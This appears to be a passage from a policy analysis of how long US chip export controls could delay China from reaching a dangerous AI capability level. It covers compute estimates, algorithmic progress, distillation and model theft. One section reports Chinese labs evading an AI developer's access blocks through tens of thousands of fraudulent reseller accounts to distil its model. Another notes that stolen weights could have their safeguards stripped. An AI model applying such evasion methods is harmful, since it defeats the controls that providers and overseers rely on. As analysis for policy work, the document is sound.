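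Anthropic replies that Beijing was already seeking self-sufficiency in chips. It launched its Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund for the chip industry years before the controls, and spent enormous sums without catching up. Anthropic also quotes an executive of a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow self-sufficiency, though as a buyer of chips he has an interest in saying so.

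The starting dates of these projects don't settle whether export controls prompted them. Reuters describes the EUV prototype as the result of a six-year state programme, so work began around 2019, before the 2022 controls. But TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* notes that Washington had been pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales since 2018. CXMT began work on HBM3E as early as 2024, possibly before the December controls on HBM. But Chinese firms were hoarding foreign HBM that autumn, so they clearly expected the controls.

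Beijing's behaviour after Washington relaxed its rules on the H20 and H200 is better evidence. If the controls were the main reason for buying Chinese chips, the pressure to do so should have eased. Instead, Chinese authorities cited security to discourage companies from buying Nvidia chips and told them to switch to domestic ones. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reports that H200s with American licences were stuck because of customs disputes and Washington's demands to monitor how buyers use them. McGuire sees the refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. He may be right, but Huawei could benefit even if Beijing was bluffing. Much of Huawei's guaranteed demand now comes from Beijing, and selling more American chips probably wouldn't remove it. The early controls may still have started the push, since a government that has lost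 its suppliers once has good reason not to depend on them again.

The dispute also depends on how many chips China would have without the controls. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Huawei's actual output for 2026 is less than a third of what those H200s would provide. So even if the controls caused all of Huawei's growth, which is unlikely, they have so far taken more compute away from China than they have added. That could change in the 2030s if the controls lead Chinese factories to grow larger than they otherwise would have. On either view, the controls would help a short halt, but they might not help one that has to last for decades.

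### What tighter equipment controls could still prevent

Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, because they bought heavily while they could. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop foreign firms from selling China most of the types it can still buy and from servicing the machines it already has. It is unclear whether the Netherlands and Japan would go along.

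A ban on new machines would work slowly. CXMT and the storage-memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China also began making its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type, in 2026, though Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expects only limited commercial use at first. The best-known Chinese model depends on lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, so stopping those lenses from leaking to China might do as much as banning whole machines. A ban would help most in the 2030s, when it could keep Chinese factories from growing as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes.

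US export controls do not cover most of the machines that align and bond two layers of silicon. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Without these machines, Huawei would find it much harder to move LogicFolding from phones to AI chips. HBM is also made by stacking chips. US controls cover the machines that Lam Research sells for cutting vertical channels through the silicon, but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. Closing that gap would restrict China at the step where it is now weakest, before CXMT has solved its yield problems.

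Only a servicing ban could reduce China's existing output. Lithography machines need constant adjustment and new parts, and IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. SMIC would suffer more than most, because every extra exposure adds another chance of error. But the ban would also put ASML's Chinese staff out of work, and a lithography expert writing as Lithos Graphein thinks a Chinese firm, Shanghai Aishengna, would hire them, take the machines apart and study the data. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also warns that the bill would speed up China's own development, though ASML stands to lose a good deal of revenue from it. Washington can probably use the ban effectively only once, because it would no longer hurt China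 after China learned to maintain the machines itself.

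## Can better algorithms or copied models make up for missing chips?

The AI that China can build depends on the chips it buys, rents and makes, but also on its methods, which improve every year, and on what it can copy from stronger models. Chip controls slow progress in methods only indirectly, by leaving Chinese researchers fewer chips for experiments, and they hardly affect copying.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

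OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects. From similar comparisons of several GPT models, Anson Ho calculates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that methods became two to five times as efficient each year.

Researchers often express such gains as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since a base year. If methods have become three times as efficient, 1,000 chips do what 3,000 did before. This matters for a cap because reaching a fixed capability takes fewer and fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If efficiency triples each year, about 1,000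 would be enough in 2024.

Published estimates of the annual gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The margin of error, quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate leaves out post-training, where developers have since made large gains. It also assumes that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false.

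Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a fall of about sixfold a year with a different method. They combined 38 tests into one scale of capability, C, and assumed that C rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b among the leading models at 0.297, which gives a factor of e^1.77, or about 6. The estimate of k is weak because it comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. One generation alone implies a fourfold fall a year and another implies a twentyfold fall, so their full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

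MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of AI ability falls. For each of several scores on a general index of AI ability, Aaron Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold a year when he averaged the scores with weights he chose himself. Leaving out two models that may have used compute wastefully lowered the 60-fold estimate to 44-fold but did not change the 16-fold estimate.

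Scher doesn't take these numbers at face value because one score gave an absurd 30,000-fold annual fall, newer models have had more training for the kind of test in the index, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more for each answer. He estimates a 20-fold fall each year, with a range of 2 to 200. A critic who thought the method exaggerated progress still forecast that developers would match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, with about 3 × 10^23 a year later. Chinese tenants can now rent at most about 750 H100s at one site without a licence. At 35% of peak speed, that many chips would need five and a half months for the original run and 13 days for the smaller one.

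Progress is probably faster behind the frontier than at it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The compute that major developers needed for a low score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or about sevenfold a year. But compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, whose training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold over the same period.

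The right rate to use for a halt depends on whether anyone has already reached the forbidden level. A Chinese company that wants to match Mythos Preview knows the result is possible and can learn from models that come close, so the catch-up rates are the better guide. If the halt stops everyone below a level nobody has reached, there is no result to copy, and the lower estimates seem more realistic. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The evidence for these rates comes from ordinary tests, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls equally fast.

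At any of these rates, a compute cap has to keep tightening. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### DeepSeek's cheap training run

After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which was built on V3, a month later, many people concluded that efficiency had overcome the export controls. DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours.

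The $6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counts 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and prices them at $2 an hour. At 35% of peak speed that comes to

2,788,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The report states that the price leaves out earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data.

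DeepSeek had far more chips than it used for the final run. Amodei's January 2025 essay mentions reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Running all year, that many chips would provide 438 million chip-hours, and the final run would use about 0.6% of them. DeepSeek spent some of the remaining time serving users, and some of the chips were probably weaker models, but even a much smaller stock would have left it many times the final run's compute for experiments.

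DeepSeek's efficiency was also less unusual than it seemed. Amodei thought V3, which came close to American models seven to ten months older, cost about what the normal fall in costs would predict. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, which specialised in small models, got about 60 times as much. These figures are averages over each company's models on a single test, so they don't rule out that V3 itself was exceptional.

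The H800s were American chips, and DeepSeek's better methods didn't lead it to use fewer chips. If the study of chip traces is right, the company created V4 Pro on thousands of the newer Blackwells.

A company with only 2,000 chips would probably not have discovered how to build V3. But DeepSeek published its methods and the model's parameters, so the next company can skip most of the experiments and needs little more compute than the final training run used. The compute used in that run is therefore a fairly good guide to how much a cap would have to deny to followers. It is a poor guide to what it takes to lead, because a leader also needs compute for all the failed attempts.

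### Whether efficiency replaces chips or multiplies them

One reading of the DeepSeek case is that better methods free China from the chip limit. Anthropic thinks better methods only multiply what a given amount of compute can do. It also thinks a lead in compute becomes a lead in methods over time, because finding better methods takes so many experiments.

Several findings support Anthropic's account of how methods improve. Some of the most important advances help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one 29th to reach a higher level. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that some advances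 bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small runs. A developer with few chips gets less out of such methods and is less likely to discover them. According to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

Past rates of progress also came from companies that were growing quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that headcount at AI companies has grown about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If controls kept Chinese companies from adding chips for years, their methods would probably improve more slowly than the estimates suggest.

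Some evidence that models can improve without larger training runs comes from America. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of recent progress. Chips also help produce data, since models now write much of their own training material, but a company can improve its data without a bigger final training run.

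It makes little difference to a cap which reading is right, because algorithms that only multiply the compute China already has are enough to break it. If a Chinese developer had a fixed stock of chips and its methods improved only twofold a year, less than any of the main estimates, its effective compute would still double every year. Anthropic's argument also assumes that the country with more compute keeps using it for research, but in a halt the United States would stop doing so, at least for the most advanced models.

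### When AI systems do the research

All the estimates so far describe progress that human researchers made. If AI systems take over the research, hiring no longer limits the number of researchers, and better methods could produce better AI researchers, which find still better methods.

Economists describe this loop with a number called the returns to research, r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If r is above 1, progress could speed up even without more chips, because each round of improvement makes possible more than enough extra research to produce the next. If r is below 1, progress without more chips would gradually slow. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Epoch AI notes that many of them assume efficiency triples each year, so r would be higher if efficiency improves faster than that. But if much of the past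 gain came from scaling up a few methods, the estimates are too high because research produced less of the gain than they assume.

Ho suspects that a shortage of compute would keep such a loop from running away, but he gives about a 15% chance to an efficiency gain of five orders of magnitude in one year. That would cut a training run of 10^27 FLOP to 10^22, which 16 H100s could finish in three weeks. No chip control could stop a country from having 16 H100s. Phil Trammell gives another reason the loop might not run away in a July 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work and combine the results, which could slow progress even if each were excellent.

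METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and called the risk of further acceleration significant. But METR assessed only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Automated research needs many chips, which favours the United States for now, but each chip can run a growing number of copies of a given model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold coming from better algorithms. Chinese companies can also use American models to help with their research, and Anthropic reports that they already do. A halt that relied on controls would have to start before China could obtain AI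 able to do most of the research itself, because after that a cap could fail within months.

### What distillation can pass on

Distillation lets a developer skip some of the research by training its model on a stronger model's answers. In an early demonstration, researchers made a smaller version of Google's BERT model that kept 97% of its abilities and took about 3% of the compute. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when others distil their models without permission.

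In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic blocks. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

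The companies mainly wanted Claude's skills in programming, using tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which provides training data for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria to guide its own model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

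None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a House committee, according to Just Security. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". In July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete promises.

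The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models is good, and not all of it comes from American companies or agencies. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. It is much less clear how much distillation contributes. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it explains at most a small part of Kimi K3, which ranked third on one general index when it came out, and credits the skill of its developer, Moonshot, in scaling up known methods. A direct test would train the same model with and without the American models' outputs, but Anthropic's account includes no such test.

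Distillation probably can't replace the main training run, because it uses far too little text. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), they would total 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. But a few well-chosen examples can have a large effect in post-training, when the model already has broad knowledge. Distillation can therefore pass on a way of reasoning, a programming style or a sense of what a good answer looks like, if the developer starts with a strong base model. Building that base model takes chips, so chip controls also limit distillation somewhat.

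Distillation also can't take the student much beyond the teacher. According to Epoch AI, it reduces the compute needed for capabilities a larger model already has, but doesn't produce higher ones. A halt would therefore limit what China could gain from distillation. The stronger model's developer can also refuse to sell access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A model that is already on sale is harder to protect. Besides blocking accounts, a company would have to stop the trade in other people's conversations with its model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade the more elusive of the two routes.

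### Published methods and stolen models

The methods behind the largest gains in efficiency are already public. Epoch AI attributes most of the improvement between the LSTM and the modern transformer to two changes. Google researchers published the first, the transformer itself, in 2017. Google's DeepMind published the second, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, in 2022. American companies now publish less, but their rivals can often work out what they did. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle that has repeated in each era of language models, in which one leading company finds an advance and jumps ahead, then others identify it, reproduce it and close the gap.

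Export controls don't stop ideas from spreading through published papers or through researchers who change jobs. At most, they could make an idea harder for a Chinese company to use, if using it requires a large training run. American companies have also adopted techniques that Chinese developers pioneered.

Stealing a model's parameters would give China much more than distilling the model would. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. China would get all of the model's abilities without paying for the training run or the experiments behind it. It could then remove the safeguards, continue training where the original developer stopped, and train other models on its outputs without needing accounts that the developer could block.

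The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each could hold a terabyte of parameters. Two servers would be enough for a small team of hackers, but not for a large programme of automated research.

A halt makes theft more important. The countries imposing the controls would probably keep their existing models, the best of which would be just below the forbidden level. China could reach the level of those models with one successful theft and save its chips for the remaining step to the forbidden level. Keeping China below a fixed level would require American companies to protect their models from a large state's intelligence service for as long as the halt lasted. Chip controls would not help with this, and a single theft could not be undone because nobody can recover every copy of a file.

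### Whether China would stall if America stopped

If Chinese progress depends on American progress, a halt in the United States should also slow China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without American models to learn from. The newsletter essay *America First* argues that if Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, the United States might be able to slow the whole frontier without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation without much empirical support, and proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

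The argument depends on Chinese companies being unable to lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, which is consistent with this. But following takes fewer resources than leading, so a company with few chips would sensibly follow even if it could lead, and its record would look the same. Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies could lead if they had to. Interconnects points out that DeepSeek released a reasoning model sooner than many American companies did, and 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more of them now stay there to work.

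It also assumes that a halt would leave Chinese developers with no American work to learn from, but for some time they would still have the existing American models, the published papers and whatever they had already collected or stolen. *America First* considers a milder policy, in which American companies hold back their new models but keep improving them internally. This could preserve the American lead. In a halt, the companies would also stop internal development, and China could close the gap by learning from what was already available.

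After that, China's prospects would depend on what the next step requires. If it mainly requires a much larger training run with known methods, China wouldn't need a leader to follow, but it would need the chips, and export controls could hold it back. If it mainly requires a new idea, the controls matter less, but Chinese researchers would have to find the idea themselves while running fewer experiments than American companies could. Either way, progress would probably be slower than it is now, perhaps closer to the three- to sixfold yearly gains in efficiency than to the 16- to 60-fold gains of developers who are catching up.

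A long halt would also give Chinese companies years to learn how to lead. It would be hard to tell when they had, because American developers usually find out what Chinese models can do when the companies release them, and a company that had passed the halted frontier might have good reasons not to release its model.

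## How long could controls hold China below a fixed level?

New chips, better methods and copied models all bring Chinese developers closer to any fixed level of capability, so a halt that relies on export controls can work only for a limited time. A short formula gives a rough idea of how long it might last. The formula is meant to show which quantities matter most, and its results are not forecasts.

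### A formula for the delay

Let K be the largest training run that a Chinese developer could carry out today, in FLOP, and let T be the size of run that would produce a dangerous system with today's methods. Each year China's hardware grows by a factor g and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. The effective compute of the largest run therefore grows by g × a a year, and China reaches the dangerous level after

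t = ln(T/K) / ln(g × a) years.

Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times as much compute as China's largest run. If each year China's hardware doubles and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the delay is ln 100 / ln 6, or 2.6 years. If methods improve sixfold a year instead, the delay falls to 1.9 years.

If the controls worked perfectly, so that China got no foreign chips and its own factories only replaced the ones that wore out, g would be 1. With methods still improving threefold a year, the delay would be 4.2 years. China would still reach the level because the same chips would do three times as much useful work each year. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year (a = 1.5), the delay would be 11.4 years. The delay becomes permanent only if g and a are both 1, meaning that China's chip stock doesn't grow and Chinese researchers find no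 better methods. Export controls directly affect only g.

| Delay in years when T/K = 100 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubles each year (g = 2) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Hardware grows 30% a year (g = 1.3) | 6.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Hardware frozen (g = 1) | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The faster training methods improve, the less chip controls delay China. If methods improve threefold a year, freezing China's hardware instead of letting it double every year adds about 19 months to the time China needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for training as a whole, the freeze adds less than six months.

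### Values for late 2026

CSIS judges that China can probably already build clusters of 100,000 GPUs, the size of the largest American ones when it made the estimate. If such a cluster were worth 100,000 H100s and ran for 90 days at 35% of its peak speed, the run would come to

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP,

or about half the estimate for Grok 4. That is a reasonable value for K. A danger level 100 times higher would then be 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 50 times Grok 4. Nobody knows whether the true level is near that. The number 100 is only a convenient assumption, and it is generous to the controls if today's best models are already close to dangerous.

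The Institute for Progress (IFP) forecasts that the compute available to China will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, which gives a g of 1.9. Leaving out chips rented abroad lowers g to about 1.7. If controls also stopped licensed sales and smuggling, only Chinese factories would add to the stock. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output imply that they would add a little over a million H100-equivalents a year until 2028 to a stock of about 3.6 million, so g would fall to about 1.3. That is roughly the lowest g that enforcement could achieve without shutting down Chinese chip production.

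China might not stay below a fixed level. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which could double China's stock in a single year. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make about 11 million as early as 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied, but it considers smuggling on that scale, worth over $40 billion, implausible.

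With g between 1.3 and 1.9, and a between 3 and 10, the delay is about one and a half to three and a half years. The delay is not very sensitive to errors in K and T, because the formula takes their logarithm. ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate of China's total compute only to within an order of magnitude, and its 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If the largest run uses a fixed share of the total and effective compute grows sixfold a year, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the delay by about seven months, and a tenfold error changes it by 15 months.

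Decisions in Washington also change K. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that exporting the maximum the rules allow, 890,000 chips, would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably one year's additions rather than China's whole stock. Still, if a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents bought 100,000 H200s, K would double and the delay would shrink by four to five months.

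### Turning a compute advantage into months

Most published estimates compare China's compute with America's instead of with a fixed level, but the ratio can be converted into a lead in years. If the United States has R times as much compute as China, and effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, China will reach today's American level of effective compute ln(R) / ln(G) years from now, provided that China's grows equally fast.

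Anthropic writes that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It attributes the figure only to "one study" and doesn't say which year the ratio refers to, or whether it counts all chips or just new ones. If frontier effective compute grows 15-fold a year, for example because the largest runs use five times as much hardware and methods become three times as efficient, an 11-fold advantage is a lead of about 11 months. If the United States then stops and China continues to grow sixfold a year, China needs about 16 months to reach the US level.

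IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China from the chips made in 2026. The range depends on whether developers can use the faster, less precise arithmetic that Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer. Unlimited sales of H200s would shrink the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. A similar IFP estimate put the advantage at 31 times under a complete ban, and less than 4 times if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip.

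| US advantage in compute | Where the ratio comes from | Lead while both continue | China's arrival after a US halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Unlimited H200 sales, worst case | 1 month | 1 month |
| 6.7 | Unlimited H200 sales, best case | 8 months | 13 months |
| 11 | Tighter controls, quoted by Anthropic | 11 months | 16 months |
| 16 | Current total, from 80,000 Hours | 12 months | 19 months |
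| 21 | No exports or smuggling, low estimate | 13 months | 20 months |
| 49 | No exports or smuggling, high estimate | 17 months | 26 months |

The table assumes 15-fold annual growth at the frontier and sixfold annual growth in China after a halt. Enforcement has diminishing returns. Raising the advantage from 6.7 to 49 times would require ending all sales and smuggling, yet it adds only 13 months to the time controls could hold China back after a halt. IFP's ratios cover a single year's chips, and China keeps the chips it already has, so the total advantage would approach those ratios only after several years. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total compute.

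The growth rates are less certain than the ratios. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. If frontier training runs grew only that fast and methods improved threefold a year, an 11-fold compute advantage would be a lead of 16 months instead of 11, because the frontier would be advancing more slowly. With the values of g and a above, China would take between 10 months (g = 1.9, a = 10) and 21 months (g = 1.3, a = 3) to make up an 11-fold gap after a halt.

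This method predicts that the United States, with 16 times as much compute, should be about 12 months ahead, but most measurements put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind. Copying probably explains much of the difference. ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead without copying, 13 to 14 months, is close to the 12-month prediction. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that compute ratios overstate the real lead as long as copying continues.

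A measured lead may therefore be a better starting point. At the growth rates in the table, if the Americans stop, China takes about one and a half times the length of their lead to catch up, because it grows more slowly than the frontier did. A lead of six and a half months would delay China by about ten months, and the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would delay it by 18 to 36. If the dangerous level is ten times above the point where the Americans stopped, China needs another 15 months.

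### What the formula leaves out

The danger level may be lower than people think, which would shorten the delay from controls. With effective compute growing sixfold a year, China would reach a level ten times above its largest run in 1.3 years, and one three times above it in about seven months. Chinese developers have already passed MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a danger level set there would give no delay.

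Another weakness is that K depends on how China distributes its chips as well as how many it has. RAND, an American research institute, argues in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China can still give a few priority projects enough compute. A smaller total would then mostly mean fewer leading companies, fewer simultaneous runs and less capacity to serve users. If Beijing seized a million H100-equivalents, about the total of foreign chips now in China, and used them all for one run, K would rise tenfold and the 2.6-year delay would halve. Moving the chips into one place would be slow and conspicuous, but CSIS mentions reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centres. This is less efficient because distant chips exchange data slowly.

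Rented chips make K even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be remotely using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of compute.

Some of the formula's omissions make the real delay longer than its estimate. It counts only the final training run, leaving out the compute for experiments and for running the finished model. Beijing probably couldn't free many chips by shutting down chatbots. ChinaTalk finds that training is already the largest use of compute in China and that casual users account for very little, even though 602 million people there had tried generative AI by December 2025.

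The best hope for a lasting cap is Anthropic's argument that better methods depend on compute, so efficiency would improve more slowly when chips are scarce. Suppose that China's hardware is frozen and that efficiency triples in the first year, but that each year's gain, measured as a logarithm, is a fifth smaller than the last. China would then need a little over eight years to make up a 100-fold gap, instead of the 4.2 years it would need if efficiency kept tripling. If the gain shrank by a quarter each year, the total improvement would level off at 81-fold and China would never close the gap. A limit on chips can therefore in principle become a lasting cap if the shortage slows research fast enough and the danger level is high enough, but nobody has shown that research slows this sharply.

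If AI systems took over much of the research, a could instead rise well above any value in the table. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. A delay of two or three years from late 2026 ends in 2028 or 2029, at the start of that range.

The halting countries might not notice when the delay had run out. CSIS thinks China would hide major advances until they were complete, for example by placing data centres on the sites of aluminium smelters, where the smelters' huge electricity use would disguise them. It expects Washington to discover some advances only one to two years afterwards. If that is right, a government relying on a two-and-a-half-year delay could be confident of only the first six to 18 months.

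### How long a halt has to last

Scher and colleagues want to halt development until researchers can build superintelligent AI safely, which they think could take decades. With T/K at 100, a cap lasts 20 years only if China's hardware and methods together improve by no more than 26% a year. Even if the hardware were frozen, methods would have to improve far more slowly than in any of the main estimates. At the slow end of the margin of error in the study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute needed halves every 14.3 months, and the cap would last only about eight years with China's hardware completely frozen.

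Controls wouldn't last much longer if the danger level were higher. If China's hardware stood still and methods improved threefold a year, controls would last 20 years only if a dangerous system initially needed 3.5 billion times as much compute as China's largest training run. It is unrealistic to expect methods to improve at that rate for two decades, since researchers would eventually run out of easy improvements. But a halt that depends on progress slowing in time relies more on luck with algorithms than on control of chips.

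Export controls look more adequate for a shorter pause, since most of the delays above are about as long as the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing. But American companies would keep improving their models during that time under his plan, which they would not do in a halt.

Halting frontier development also weakens one of the main arguments that controls work better over time. CSIS expects China to keep up for now by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips, but to fall behind later, when a single leading model needs millions of GPUs. That argument assumes the frontier keeps advancing. If it stops, the amount of compute China needs to catch up stops rising and begins to fall as methods improve.

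The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes China, but it doesn't rely on chip limits alone. Because models could keep improving without larger training runs, it also restricts research into AI algorithms, using interviews and whistleblowers to help catch violations. In the formula, this means holding down a as well as g. The controlling countries could forbid such research at home, but not in China unless the Chinese government agrees. Scher and colleagues also expect that an agreement between only the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably fail within a couple of years as the next closest developer caught up.

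## Would the countries that control the supply keep the controls in place?

The delays calculated in the previous section assume that the controls never loosen. Nobody can recall chips after delivery, so one lax year could undo much of what several strict years achieved. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the January 2026 rules would let up to 890,000 H200s into China, with about as much computing power in total as all the foreign chips already there.

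If each year brought a 10% chance of a lapse on that scale, the controls would have a 73% chance of surviving a three-year pause and a 12% chance of surviving a 20-year halt. The 10% is only an illustration, and the record since 2022 gives reasons for both a higher and a lower figure.

### Washington's reasons to loosen and to tighten

US policy on the best chips has been fairly steady. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, told Mallaby that the first Trump administration found a legal way in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and that the Biden administration applied it to all of China two years later. President Trump has since refused to let China buy Blackwell chips.

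US policy on all but the best chips has changed often. In 2025 alone, the government reversed itself on the H20, the AI Diffusion Rule and the blacklisting of subsidiaries. McGuire calls the result "incoherent". One of these changes seems to have accidentally created a loophole. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) explains that the Biden administration had included its limits on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in the Diffusion Rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule, their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells. The Commerce Department issued a clarification a year later, on 31 May 2026.

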